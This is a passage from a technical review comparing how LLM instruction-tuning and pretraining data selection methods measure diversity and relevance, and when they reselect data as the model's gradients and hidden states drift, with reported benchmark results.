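Wu and colleagues have better evidence that diversity itself matters. They drew random, equal-sized subsets of Dolly with different Vendi scores and trained a model on each. More diverse subsets mostly gave better models, and moving from the lowest range of Vendi scores to the middle one often added more than 10 points. This supports measuring diversity with hidden states, but it doesn't show that the measure needs updating.

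### Methods that update scores but keep similarity fixed

Several other methods select in rounds and also aim for diversity. In the three below, the model's feedback changes the value assigned to an example or a group of examples, but not the measure of similarity among candidates.

| Method | Similarity among candidates | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseEvol | Hidden states of the current model | The similarities themselves |
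| Diversify and Conquer | Clusters of embeddings from a separate text model | How often each cluster is sampled |
| IterIT | Shared word sequences in the responses | Each example's difficulty score |
| LEAD | Clusters built once, before training | Each example's estimated loss, and which clusters to use |

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversify and Conquer*, cluster the pool with k-means on embeddings from the AI company Cohere. They select the training examples in three equal batches. After training on each batch, the model answers that batch's prompts, and a reward model (which predicts how much people would like an answer) scores both its answers and the original responses. Clusters whose original responses score much higher than the model's answers get more weight in the next round.

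Llama-2-7B averaged 46.9 over six benchmarks when fine-tuned on 10,000 examples selected in rounds from a pool of 196,000, compared with 46.2 for a single selection from the same kind of clusters and 43.8 for random choice. The gain over a single selection depended on the outside grader. When the score came from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, the average was only about 45, below the single selection. Yu and colleagues also varied the number of clusters, which mattered more than the feedback. Single selections ranged from 43.0 to 47.7, and the best, with 2,048 clusters, beat the version with feedback.

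The benefit of feedback also didn't transfer reliably to other models. Yu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to guide the selection, then trained two other models on the selected data. Mistral-7B improved from 54.5 with a single selection to 55.3 with feedback, but Llama-3-8B fell from 61.2 to 59.6, slightly below random selection. They suggest that a more thoroughly trained model learns less from examples that are new to Llama-2.

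Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, update a score for each example instead of each cluster. Their method, IterIT, measures difficulty as

perplexity of the response given the instruction / perplexity of the response alone.

A value near 1 means the instruction hardly helps the model predict the response. IterIT computes this ratio for the whole pool before training and keeps the 15% with the highest values. Before each later epoch, it recomputes the ratio only for those examples. It then multiplies the ratio by a diversity score that rewards responses with informative word sequences not yet covered by the chosen examples. The diversity score depends only on the text, not on the checkpoint.

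Difficulty scores changed quickly. After one epoch, 55.31% of the examples ranked in the top 5% had not been in the initial selection, so the two subsets overlapped by about 45%. IterIT's actual selections changed much less. Its subsets for the first and second epochs have a Jaccard similarity (shared examples divided by all examples in either subset) of 78.88%, which for subsets of equal size means an overlap of 88%. The subsets for the first and third epochs overlap by 83%. The fixed diversity score and the reduced candidate set probably explain much of this stability.

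When Jia and colleagues kept the initial subset for all three epochs, the average over seven benchmarks fell consistently. This supports updating the difficulty score, although the updates also let the model see about a fifth more distinct examples. Swapping in the same number of random candidates at each epoch could control for this. The diversity score had a clear effect without any updates. With Llama-3-8B and the Alpaca dataset, the average fell from 58.74 to 56.29 when the score was removed, and to 55.83 when it was computed from the instructions instead of the responses.

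Lin, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, avoid rescoring the pool at all. Before training, they make one pass over about 600,000 examples and group them by difficulty, then by the type of task. During training, a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which options pay off, picks a difficulty group. LEAD then takes the examples with the highest estimated loss from each task cluster in that group. It estimates an example's score as

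(1 − b) × (latest loss + predicted change) + b × previous score,

where b is 0.1 in the best setting. The latest loss is a by-product of training, and the predicted change comes from the size and direction of earlier updates. Training produces new losses only for the examples it uses, so most of the pool's scores must rest on the initial pass plus predictions.

On Llama-3.1-8B with 15,000 selected examples, selecting once by plain loss averaged 63.16 over four benchmarks, and selecting repeatedly averaged 64.33. Replacing plain loss with the smoothed and corrected estimate raised the average to 66.62, so improving the selection score helped more than repeating the selection. Removing the task clusters lowered performance by 1.23 points. None of these comparisons updates the clusters, so they can't show whether similarities computed before training had gone out of date.

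Lin and colleagues also tracked how many of the 15,000 highest-scoring examples at the start were still among the top 15,000 later. The share was 77% after one iteration, 98% after four and 67% after ten. Because the share rose before falling again, two checkpoints are not enough to infer steady drift. Comparing the start with iteration 4 alone, for example, would suggest that almost nothing had changed.

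Both studies also tried k-center selection, the problem that farthest-point selection addresses, as a baseline. Yu and colleagues got 42.7 with it, below random choice. Lin and colleagues got an average over three models within 0.01 points of random choice. DiverseEvol did much better with a similar rule, but it used far smaller training sets, other pools and a different kind of evaluation, so the comparison doesn't prove that updated embeddings caused the better results.

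### How earlier choices shape later ones

When the method measures distances between examples using the current model's hidden states, each selection influences the next. Training on the chosen examples changes the hidden states, and therefore the distances the method uses to choose more examples.

Suppose the early rounds contain mostly mathematics. In the pretrained model's hidden states, the most isolated remaining recipe is 0.5 away from its nearest chosen example and the most isolated mathematics problem is 0.4 away, so selecting with that model would add the recipe next. Training on mathematics may teach the model to tell such problems apart. If the mathematics problem's distance grows to 0.6, the method picks more mathematics, and the next model trains on an even narrower set. Training could also make the problems look more alike, and if the distance shrinks to 0.2, the method picks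 recipes, which corrects the imbalance.

Either outcome is plausible because fine-tuning changes representations most for text that resembles the training data, as in the earlier BERT experiments. To detect the effect, one could also train a second model on a random subset of the same size in each round and select examples with its hidden states. If the two selections agree, the drift comes from fine-tuning in general, not from the particular examples chosen. Repeating the procedure from several random starts would show how much the first 100 examples matter.

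Diversity scores can be misleading when the current model selects the data again in each round. Wu and colleagues report that the Vendi score of DiverseEvol's training set soon exceeds that of the whole pool, but they don't specify which model provides the embeddings. If each round's score uses that round's model, changes in the model and changes in the data both affect the scores. Scoring every round's set with the same model would remove the effect of changes in the model.

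Fixed similarities don't prevent feedback either. In each round, Diversify and Conquer multiplies a cluster's weight by its latest score. If two clusters start with equal weights and one scores 1.5 times as high as the other in two successive rounds, it ends up with 2.25 times the other's weight. With 512 clusters, a setting Yu and colleagues tried, the first round supplies only six or seven examples per cluster, so an unlucky draw can reduce a cluster's share in all later rounds. Yu and colleagues also mention reward hacking, in which selection exploits flaws in the grader, as a problem for future work.

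### Retraining from the original weights or continuing

DiverseEvol returns to the pretrained weights in each round, as is common in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses examples for people to label. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2018) retrains from scratch to avoid badly overfitting the data from earlier rounds. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) found that networks trained from scratch were about 4 percentage points better in the second and third rounds than networks that continued from the previous round's weights, but the gap shrank as the training set grew and eventually disappeared.

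Continuing from the previous round's weights takes less compute than restarting, and its poorer results can be partly remedied. *Reducing the Long Tail Losses in Scientific Emulations with Active Learning* (2021) uses shrink-and-perturb, which multiplies the previous weights by a number between 0 and 1 and adds random noise before training resumes. Applying this to a whole language model would damage what the model learned in pretraining. Shrinking only the change made by fine-tuning, for example by scaling down a LoRA adapter, would be more sensible but would need testing.

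Language models are usually restarted from pretrained weights instead of random ones. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) does this and trains on all the data collected so far, assuming that new labels cost more than the additional training. That reasoning doesn't apply to an instruction pool that already has responses, so compute matters more there.

In DiverseEvol, embedding the pool takes more compute than retraining the model. On Dolly, the eleven fine-tuning runs together process 6,600 examples for three epochs, which takes about 40% as much compute as embedding the pool ten times. That percentage is lower for a larger pool. Embedding the pool only every second or third round would save more compute than continuing from the previous round's weights.

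Continuing from the previous round's weights also trains the model on some examples more than others. If DiverseEvol did this, with three epochs on the growing set in each round, the first 100 examples would get 33 passes by the end and the last 100 would get three. The model would fit the early examples far more closely, and its hidden states might then separate them from the rest of the pool for that reason alone. Retraining from the pretrained model in each round gives every chosen example three passes, and each round's model is only a short training run away from the pretrained one. The short run limits drift, so updating the embeddings can also be expected to help less.

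IterIT and LEAD select data again during one continuous training run, where drift can accumulate. Yu and colleagues describe continued fine-tuning, but their pseudocode starts again from the base model and trains it on all the data selected so far.

### Effects over several stages of fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model in stages, and the data chosen for one stage affects the starting point for the next. In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) study a sequence of stages covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. At each stage, they give every selection method the same budget and use the data it selects to train a LoRA adapter on a model of about eight billion weights. They measure performance on the current stage, how quickly the model learns early in the next, and forgetting, which is the average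 drop from a model's best earlier scores.

The paper doesn't name the model, lists "candidate datasets", and describes an "intended implementation", so it's unclear what was run, and its figures need independent confirmation. The table shows some of the results for a 25% budget. Results with a spread are averages over three runs.

| Selection method | Current stage | Early learning on next stage | Forgetting | Gradient concentration |
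|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 0.31 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 0.58 |
| Gradient-based | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 0.63 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| Usefulness and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 0.39 |
| Long-Horizon Aware Selection | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 0.25 |

Selecting by loss or gradient gave some of the best results on the current stage, but it slowed learning on the next stage and nearly doubled forgetting compared with random choice. These methods, which always target the current model's weaknesses, also picked the least diverse updates, as measured by gradient concentration. Gradient concentration is the share of the selected gradients' variation that lies along one direction. It corresponds to the largest eigenvalue in the Vendi score, except that longer gradients count for more.

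Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of one training step. Two selections can improve the current task equally but move the weights in different directions, and only one of those directions may help the next task. The harm was greatest when consecutive stages had little in common, such as mathematics followed by code or safety. When stages shared many skills, selecting data by loss or gradient could help the next stage.

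Long-Horizon Aware Selection, the paper's own method, adds rewards for covering skills missing from earlier selections and for helping on a small sample of likely future tasks. It also penalises repeated choices of the same kind. Its lead may come partly from the sample of future tasks, which the other methods don't have.

The pure diversity method, which uses farthest-point selection in a frozen embedding space, was slightly better than random choice on every measure in the table. Reselecting with the current model's hidden states might do better or worse over several stages, since those states would reflect every earlier selection. Neither version could add skills that are missing from the current pool. For example, a very diverse subset of a pool of mathematics problems can still leave the model worse at code.

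## Selecting again during training with fresh gradients

Much of the work on reselecting data with fresh gradients developed from gradient matching, a method for finding a small weighted subset whose combined gradient is close to that of the whole pool.

### Matching the pool's gradient

Let gᵢ(θ) be the plain gradient of candidate i, with its length kept. Gradient matching chooses a subset S and non-negative weights wⱼ that make

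‖Σᵢ gᵢ(θ) − Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ(θ)‖

small, where i runs over the pool and j over the subset. A step on the weighted subset then moves the model almost as a step on the whole pool would. Shen, Zhang and colleagues, in *BRIEF*, illustrate this with eight examples that fall into three groups with identical gradients, of sizes 3, 3 and 2. One example from each group, with weights 3, 3 and 2, matches the pool almost perfectly.

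This objective involves no target set, so it doesn't measure relevance. It discourages redundancy, because giving an example more weight has the same effect as adding a second copy. But it doesn't measure diversity, because if half the pool has gradient g and the other half has −g, the gradients sum to zero and an empty subset matches that sum.

CRAIG (2020) avoids that failure by minimising an upper bound on the error,

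Σᵢ minⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖,

which adds up each candidate's distance to its nearest chosen example. Each chosen example's weight is the number of candidates nearest to it. With a budget of two, CRAIG would take one example from each half of the pool above. For normalised gradients, the squared distance is 2 − 2Kᵢⱼ, so the bound would depend only on the similarity matrix. With lengths kept, examples that the model has already learned all have gradients near zero, and one of them can represent the rest whatever their content.

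GRAD-MATCH (2021) minimises the error directly with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the example that best explains the remaining error and refits the weights. According to *Towards Sustainable Learning* (Yang, Kang and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), this procedure has weaker guarantees than CRAIG's greedy one and sometimes finds too few examples, so the rest have to be chosen at random.

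### Why the match goes out of date

For linear regression and some other convex models, the distance between two examples' input features limits how far apart their gradients can be at any point in training. One selection before training is then enough, and such subsets have sped up learning by as much as six times. Deep networks have no such limit. If the weights move by Δ, the error vector e changes to approximately

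e(θ + Δ) ≈ e(θ) + (Σᵢ Hᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼHⱼ)Δ,

where each H is an example's Hessian. The selection made e(θ) small but did nothing about the difference in brackets, so the error grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

A model with a single weight θ is trained on two examples, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and 2(θ − 0.25)². At θ = 0 both gradients are −1, so the first example with weight 2 gives the same total gradient as the pair.

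| θ | Gradient of the pair | Gradient of the subset | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −1.50 | −1.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | +0.50 | −1.00 | 1.50 |

At θ = 0.5, a step on the subset moves the model in the wrong direction. The cosine similarity between the two candidate examples was 1 at the first checkpoint and is now −1, the largest possible change.

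Yang and colleagues saw the same kind of error when they trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using CRAIG to choose 10% of the images at the start of every epoch. The error could become very large within a few training steps, and the trained network could do very poorly. Staleness contributed, but so did the very large weights on some images, which made the gradients of small batches drawn from the subset erratic even when the gradient of the whole subset matched that of the full dataset well.

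### Reselecting when a forecast of the loss fails

Their own method, CREST, decides when to reselect by forecasting the loss. At each selection it computes the subset's weighted gradient g and Hessian H and predicts the loss after a move of δ as

F(δ) = L(θ₀) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

Training continues on the same subset for as long as F stays close to the actual loss L on the full data. With a tolerance τ, one can write the condition for reselecting as

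|F(δ) − L(θ₀ + δ)| / L(θ₀ + δ) > τ.

The full Hessian would be far too large to store, so CREST estimates only its diagonal, using random vectors.

In the one-weight example, using total losses, the pair's loss at θ = 0 is 0.625 and the subset's forecast is 0.625 − 2δ + δ². Suppose τ is 5%. At δ = 0.1, the forecast is 0.435 and the actual loss is 0.450, a gap of 3.3%, so training continues. At δ = 0.25, the forecast is 0.188 and the actual loss is 0.281, a gap of 33%, so the method selects again.

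Both losses here are exactly quadratic, so the forecast fails only because the subset has the wrong curvature. The test also reacts late, because the gradient error grows with δ while the gap in the loss grows with δ². Even a tight tolerance on the loss can therefore allow a poor gradient match. At δ = 0.1, the subset's gradient was already 20% too long.

The test has the same weakness for measuring diversity as choosing checkpoints by falls in the loss, because neither measures how similar the candidates are to each other.

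CREST keeps each selection small by drawing several random samples from the pool and picking one training batch from each. It selects using gradients at the input to the last layer, which need little more than a forward pass to compute. It also stops considering examples whose loss has stayed very low for several steps. In tests on three image collections and on 570,000 sentence pairs with the language model RoBERTa, CREST trained 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast as using all the data, and lost less accuracy than the other selection methods. The most useful examples were easy ones at first and harder ones later. This is evidence that an example's value changes during training, but it doesn't show how similarity among examples changes.

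### Selecting for every batch

A method that selects for each training step has no stale features at all. Let g_v be the gradient of a target example and H_v its Hessian. After a step on the examples in S with learning rate η, the target's loss falls by about

η Σᵢ ⟨g_v, gᵢ⟩ − ½η² Σᵢⱼ gᵢᵀH_v gⱼ.

The single sum adds up each example's usual relevance score. The double sum lowers the combined value of two examples that push the model the same way along a direction in which the target's loss curves upwards. GREATS (2024) uses this kind of approximation to build each batch greedily from a larger set of candidates, so it combines relevance with a penalty for redundancy.

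The penalty only applies within a batch. In a pool of 270,000 examples, a given example and its one near-duplicate would land in the same random set of 256 candidates about 0.1% of the time. Fresh gradients partly make up for this, because after a step on one copy, the other copy's gradient is usually shorter and its relevance score falls. A method that scores by cosine ignores the gradient's length, so it loses this benefit.

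More recently, in *OPUS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues proposed selecting data in every iteration of pretraining. They argue that earlier online methods either require too much computation at scale or score examples by raw gradients, which can point in a different direction from the optimiser's update. For similarity among candidates, this mismatch raises the earlier question of how to adjust gradients for Adam, but now v may also change at every step.

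### Reselecting once per epoch on Llama-2-7B

*ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison between selecting once and reselecting in instruction tuning. It compares LESS with Dynamic, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Dynamic trains for 20 warmup steps, scores every candidate by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the target's, and trains on the top 5% for an epoch. It repeats the scoring with the current model before each later epoch. Its premise is that relevance scores from a single checkpoint become less informative as training continues.

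The pool had 407,740 examples, and each selection kept 20,387. The table shows averages over three runs with Llama-2-7B. HumanEval tests programming.

| Method | MMLU | TyDiQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.3 | 48.5 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 32.5 |
| LESS, selecting once | 47.0 | 53.2 | 27.3 | 17.7 | 36.3 |
| Dynamic, selecting each epoch | 47.8 | 57.6 | 27.5 | 19.2 | 38.0 |

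Dynamic was ahead on all four benchmarks, but nearly two thirds of the total gain came from TyDiQA, and the gap on GSM8K is well within the variation between runs. With the newer Qwen2.5-3B, Dynamic scored 67.3 on TyDiQA and LESS scored 66.8. On HumanEval, Dynamic scored 40.0 and LESS scored 36.9, which is lower than the 38.4 for random choice.

Besides selecting at different times, LESS and Dynamic use different gradients. LESS takes them from a run on random data, while Dynamic takes them from the model that is learning the selected data. Dynamic can also use a different 5% in each of the four epochs, so its model may see up to four times as many distinct examples. Training on Dynamic's four subsets in shuffled order would show how much of the gain comes from this extra variety.

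For a single target task, reselecting takes about as much compute as LESS. Both methods compute gradients for the whole pool four times, and Dynamic replaces LESS's long warmup run with 20 steps. With several targets, Dynamic takes more compute. LESS can reuse its candidate features for any target because its warmup data are random, but each Dynamic run soon has its own model and needs its own gradients. For four targets, LESS needs four passes over the pool and Dynamic needs 13, even if all the targets share the gradients for the first selection.

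Both methods measure only relevance, one example at a time, so reselecting never separates two identical candidates.

ClusterUCB, the paper's new method, computes fewer gradients. It groups the candidates into 150 clusters by gradient similarity after the first 20 steps. At later selections it computes gradients for only 20% of the pool, mostly from the clusters whose relevance scores so far have the highest mean plus one standard deviation. This reduces Dynamic's gradient computation from four passes over the pool to the equivalent of 1.6, and its average score falls from 38.0 to 37.6. LESS averages 36.8 with the reduced budget, slightly more than with the full one.

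The clusters depend on similarity among candidates, so how well they work later in training is a rough sign of whether those similarities have drifted. Wang and colleagues kept the original clusters and measured what share of the truly highest-scoring examples the method still found. At the first checkpoint it found between 69% and 94%, depending on the task, and on most tasks the share declined during training. They conclude that updating the clusters might help. But the target's gradient also changes during training, which could spread the relevant examples over more clusters even if the candidates' similarities stayed the same. Clustering again at a later checkpoint and comparing the new clusters with the originals would separate these explanations.

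### Predicting influence during pretraining

Pretraining pools are too large for repeated gradient passes, so *MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) replaces most of the gradient computation with predictions from a small BERT model. It trains the current language model for one step on each document in a held-out sample, separately, and records how much the loss on a reference task falls. The BERT model learns to predict this fall from the document's text, then scores the entire corpus. After a first stage on random data, *MATES* updates the BERT model every 10,000 steps and samples 20% of the corpus for the next stage, favouring high scores.

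The measured influences changed a lot between stages in a model with one billion weights.

| Steps | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 40,000 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1 |

The correlation between neighbouring stages rises from 0.41 to 0.62, which suggests that the drift slows. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the top fifths at neighbouring stages would share only about 39% to 51% of their documents. Some of this disagreement may come from the measurement, since a single step on one document changes the loss very little. Comparing two checkpoints a few steps apart would show how much of the disagreement comes from this source.

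A 410-million-parameter model trained on data selected by MATES averaged 45.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.5 when trained on random data. For a one-billion-parameter model, the averages were 47.5 and 46.4. These gains are no larger than the reported standard errors. Selection took 21.7% of total compute for the smaller model and 11.5% for the larger one. LESS, which computed gradients for the full corpus, scored 44.6 on the smaller model and took about 39 times as much compute as training on random data.

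Like Dynamic, MATES measures relevance and assumes that the benefits of separate documents add up. Its random sampling adds some variety, but it never compares documents with each other. SemDeDup, one of the baselines, does compare them, using fixed embeddings to remove near-duplicates once. It scored 45.2 and 47.1 on the two models, more than half of the gain that MATES got from repeated selection.

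### Gradient matching for instruction tuning

BRIEF, published in 2026, returns to gradient matching and selects only once, after one epoch of warmup on 5% of the pool. Shen and colleagues split an example's loss into two parts. The knowledge part is the loss on the response when the model doesn't see the instruction, and the instruction part is the remainder. (The exponential of the remainder is the same perplexity ratio that IterIT uses as its difficulty score.)

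A subset can match the total gradient while getting both parts badly wrong, if the two errors point in opposite directions and cancel. BRIEF therefore measures the distance between two candidates as

d = d_K/α + d_I/(1 − α),

where d_K and d_I are the distances between their knowledge gradients and between their instruction gradients. It searches for a good α between 0 and 1, then selects with CRAIG's nearest-representative rule. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks and three runs, with 5% of the roughly 900,000 examples in Tulu 3.

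| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-Nemo-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.4 | 60.1 | 38.6 |
| CRAIG | 38.9 | 60.7 | 39.1 |
| GRAD-MATCH | 39.0 | 60.7 | 39.3 |
| BRIEF | 42.1 | 63.4 | 41.0 |

Ordinary gradient matching beat random choice by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. BRIEF did much better with the same number of selections, so changing what to match helped far more than ordinary matching did. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether reselecting would improve any of the methods.

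They did vary the warmup, which changes the checkpoint used to measure distances among candidates. This tests the choice of checkpoint for measuring diversity more directly than the LESS experiments, which varied the checkpoint used to score relevance. The step counts below assume batches of 128, as in the main runs.

| Pool | Steps in 5% warmup | Model | No warmup | 5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
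| Tulu 3 | 350 | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.15 | 42.09 | 42.55 |
| Tulu 3 | 350 | Qwen3-4B | 60.11 | 63.38 | 63.73 |
| Code | 29 | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.38 | 26.51 | 26.96 |
| Code | 29 | Qwen3-4B | 41.15 | 43.73 | 44.01 |
| Magpie | 4 | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.55 | 19.11 | 19.37 |
| Magpie | 4 | Qwen3-4B | 28.06 | 31.56 | 31.72 |

A 5% warmup added between 1.6 and 3.5 points in all six cases, and a warmup twenty times as long added at most another 0.5. Distances computed at an early checkpoint were therefore nearly as useful as those computed at a much later one, so reselection could gain little here. But these distances depend on gradient length, so some of the early improvement could come from changes in length, which cosine similarity ignores.

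The Magpie pool has only 10,000 examples, so a 5% warmup would last about four steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.000005. It is hard to see how so little training could improve the distances as much as 350 steps did. Either the gradients change extremely early, or something other than the weights differed between the two conditions.

### Choosing when to reselect

Selecting again at a fixed interval, such as every epoch, would remove most of BRIEF's compute savings. Training for four epochs on all of Tulu 3 took 123.6 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), compared with 32.2 for BRIEF including selection and 6.1 for a random 5% of the data. Subtracting training and the warmup from BRIEF's total leaves about 24.6 for one selection. Repeating the selection before each of the last three epochs would raise the total to about 106, and the savings over full training would fall from 74% to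 14%.

Tang, Li and Chen (2026), in *GRACE*, try to avoid unnecessary updates. Their method builds a new training subset at fixed intervals, each time from a random sample of the pool. It maximises a weighted sum of two scores, one that favours moderately difficult examples and one that rewards coverage:

Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ),

where h is an example's average last-layer hidden state and j runs over the subset. At the end of each interval, GRACE recomputes the size of the output error for a few recently trained examples. It updates its stored features only if these errors have changed by more than a threshold.

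This check takes little compute, but it measures difficulty, while the coverage score depends on hidden states. The check also uses examples the model has just trained on, whose errors should shrink fastest, so it may trigger updates that the rest of the pool doesn't need.

| Method | When it selects | How it treats redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| CRAIG, as tested on images | Every epoch | Only through gradient matching |
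| CREST | When the loss forecast fails | Only through gradient matching |
| BRIEF | Once | Only through gradient matching |
| GREATS | Every batch | Explicit penalty within the batch |
| GRACE | Fixed interval, updating features after a check | Explicit reward for coverage |
| Dynamic | Every epoch | None, scores examples one at a time |
| MATES | Every 10,000 steps | None, scores examples one at a time |

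The Dynamic results give some support for reselecting every epoch when the goal is relevance to a target, particularly when there is only one target task. None of these experiments compares reselecting with selecting once under the same diversity rule. A sensible default is to select after a short warmup and reselect only if the similarities have changed.

To check this, one can recompute the gradients of a fixed sample of candidates from time to time and apply the earlier measures of drift. If nearest-neighbour overlap is low, or if a new selection from the sample would be much more diverse than the current one, a full reselection may be worth the compute. A sample of 1,000 candidates needs about as many gradients as eight training batches of 128, so checking every 50 steps would add about 16% to the gradient computation.

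## Reusing old gradient features and recomputing only some

A full reselection requires new gradients for every candidate, including the many that have almost no chance of being selected. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether most of the old features can be kept and only a few recomputed. Their method, Cached Diverse Influence Selection (CDIS), ranks candidates by relevance to a target set. It promotes diversity through quotas on the source and length of the examples, rather than by comparing candidates for similarity.

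The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, and pools of 10,000 examples. Half of each pool was GSM8K mathematics problems, and the other half was Dolly instructions, except in one pool that used FLAN V2 instead of Dolly. The target set was either 100 GSM8K examples or 285 MMLU examples, and each selection kept the top 10% of the pool, or 1,000 examples.

A warmup run of 132 steps, with eight examples per step, saved a checkpoint every 40 steps. In the main test, the candidates' features came from step 80 and the selection took place at step 120. The target's gradient v was always fresh, since recomputing it for a few hundred examples takes little compute. If gᵢ is candidate i's feature, the stale and fresh scores are

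stale: gᵢ(80) · v(120), and fresh: gᵢ(120) · v(120).

The warmup used only a random 7% of Dolly, so it included none of the mathematics problems that make up half the pool. LESS drew its warmup sample from the whole pool, and the features might drift differently after that kind of warmup.

### What 40 steps change

The stale and fresh scores had rank correlations of 0.952 to 0.991, but the stale scores recovered only 78% to 90% of the 1,000 examples that the fresh scores selected. The table also shows the overlap after recomputing some of the features, as explained below.

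| Model, second source and target | Rank correlation | Stale features only | 10% recomputed | 20% recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Dolly, GSM8K, sample 1 | 0.987 | 85.6% | 89.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Dolly, GSM8K, sample 2 | 0.976 | 78.2% | 82.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Dolly, GSM8K, sample 3 | 0.988 | 81.7% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dolly, GSM8K | 0.991 | 88.9% | 92.0% | 100% |
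| Qwen3-4B, FLAN V2, GSM8K | 0.989 | 85.5% | 89.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Dolly, MMLU, sample 1 | 0.969 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Dolly, MMLU, sample 2 | 0.952 | 89.6% | 92.1% | 99.6% |

The setting with the lowest correlation has the highest overlap, so the correlation is a poor guide to how much the selections overlap. Besides the reasons given earlier, this is because the pool has two very different halves, mathematics problems and Dolly examples. If every mathematics problem outscored every Dolly example at both steps, the rank correlation would be 0.75 even if the order within each half were scrambled between steps. Under the same assumption, an overall correlation of 0.976 would mean a correlation of only about 0.90 within each half.

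An overlap of 78% may reduce relevance only slightly, because the examples that drop out tend to have scores close to the cut-off. In the ClusterUCB experiments by Wang and colleagues, even the selection that included only 69% of the truly highest-scoring examples had 95.5% of the highest possible total score.

### Recomputing the candidates near the top

CDIS repeats four steps at each new checkpoint:

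1. Score every candidate with its stored feature and the target's new gradient.
2. Recompute the features of the top fraction p of that ranking and store them in place of the old ones.
3. On these candidates, fit a straight line that predicts the fresh score from the stale one, and use it to correct the stale scores of all the others.
4. Select from the combined scores.

The correction puts fresh and stale scores on a common scale. It made almost no difference in the main test once p reached 0.2, but it mattered when p was small or the features were old. With features from step 40, a selection at step 80 and p = 0.1, recomputing without the correction left the overlap at 63.1%, the same as with no recomputing. The fresh scores were presumably higher overall, so the 1,000 recomputed candidates all still ranked above the rest. With the correction, the overlap rose to 68.9%.

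Let sᵢ be a candidate's fresh score and cᵢ its corrected stale score. Let ε be the largest gap between the two across the candidate pool, and let τ be the lowest fresh score in the true top k. CDIS provably selects the true top k if it recomputes every candidate with cᵢ ≥ τ − ε and no two fresh scores are equal.

- A candidate in the true top k has sᵢ ≥ τ, so its corrected score cᵢ is at least τ − ε. CDIS therefore recomputes it and ranks it by its exact score.
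- A candidate that CDIS doesn't recompute has cᵢ < τ − ε, so it enters the final ranking with a score below τ.
- A recomputed candidate outside the true top k enters with its exact score, which is also below τ.

The true top k therefore all score at least τ and every other candidate scores less, so the selection is exact. For example, if τ is 0.50 and ε is 0.05, CDIS has to recompute the gradient features of every candidate with a corrected score of 0.45 or more. If 1,800 of the 10,000 candidates reach that score, p must be at least 0.18.

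The candidates to recompute always include the whole true top k, so p can't be smaller than k/N, the share selected from a pool of size N. In their abstract, Su and colleagues suggest that any p at or above k/N is enough as long as the error is bounded. Neither the proof nor their results support this, since p = 0.1, which equals k/N in these experiments, recovered only 83% to 92% of the subset. They recommend p = 0.3, which adds a margin of 0.2 for drift and recovered the exact subset in all seven settings.

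The proof shows why the margin is necessary but can't give its size in advance, because τ and ε depend on the fresh scores of the whole pool. ε is also a worst case, so one badly predicted candidate can make the condition very hard to meet even if that candidate doesn't affect the selection.

CDIS's results depend as much on which candidates it recomputes as on how many. Recomputing a random 30% of the pool recovered 89% of the subset for Qwen3-4B and 92% for Llama, only about three percentage points more than recomputing nothing.

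### The saving in compute

With T checkpoints, CDIS computes every feature once at the first checkpoint and a fraction p at each later one, so each candidate needs an average of

1 + (T − 1)p

gradient features. For four checkpoints and p = 0.3, this is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, instead of 4. On the LESS pool, where each checkpoint took 12 GPU hours, the same rule would reduce 48 hours to about 23.

On one A6000 GPU, computing the features for Qwen3-4B at step 120 took 3,936 seconds for the whole pool and 1,087 seconds for 30% of it. This was about 3.6 times as fast, rather than the 3.3 times expected from the number of candidates, because the candidates near the top were shorter than average. Each repeat was 3.37 times as fast when the time for the target's gradients and the selection itself was included.

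The first selection saves no time because it has to fill the cache. Two selections together run 1.54 times as fast, and five run 2.29 times as fast. If the time for each selection also includes training a model on the chosen data, the speed-up cannot exceed 2.07 times on this pool. CDIS is therefore useful for combining several checkpoints or reselecting during training, but not for selecting once after a warmup.

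### Older features and a warning sign

The table below covers longer gaps and an earlier cache, all for Qwen3-4B on the first pool sample. Agreement is the rank correlation between stale and fresh scores on the recomputed candidates. Computing it needs no extra gradients, since those candidates already have both scores.

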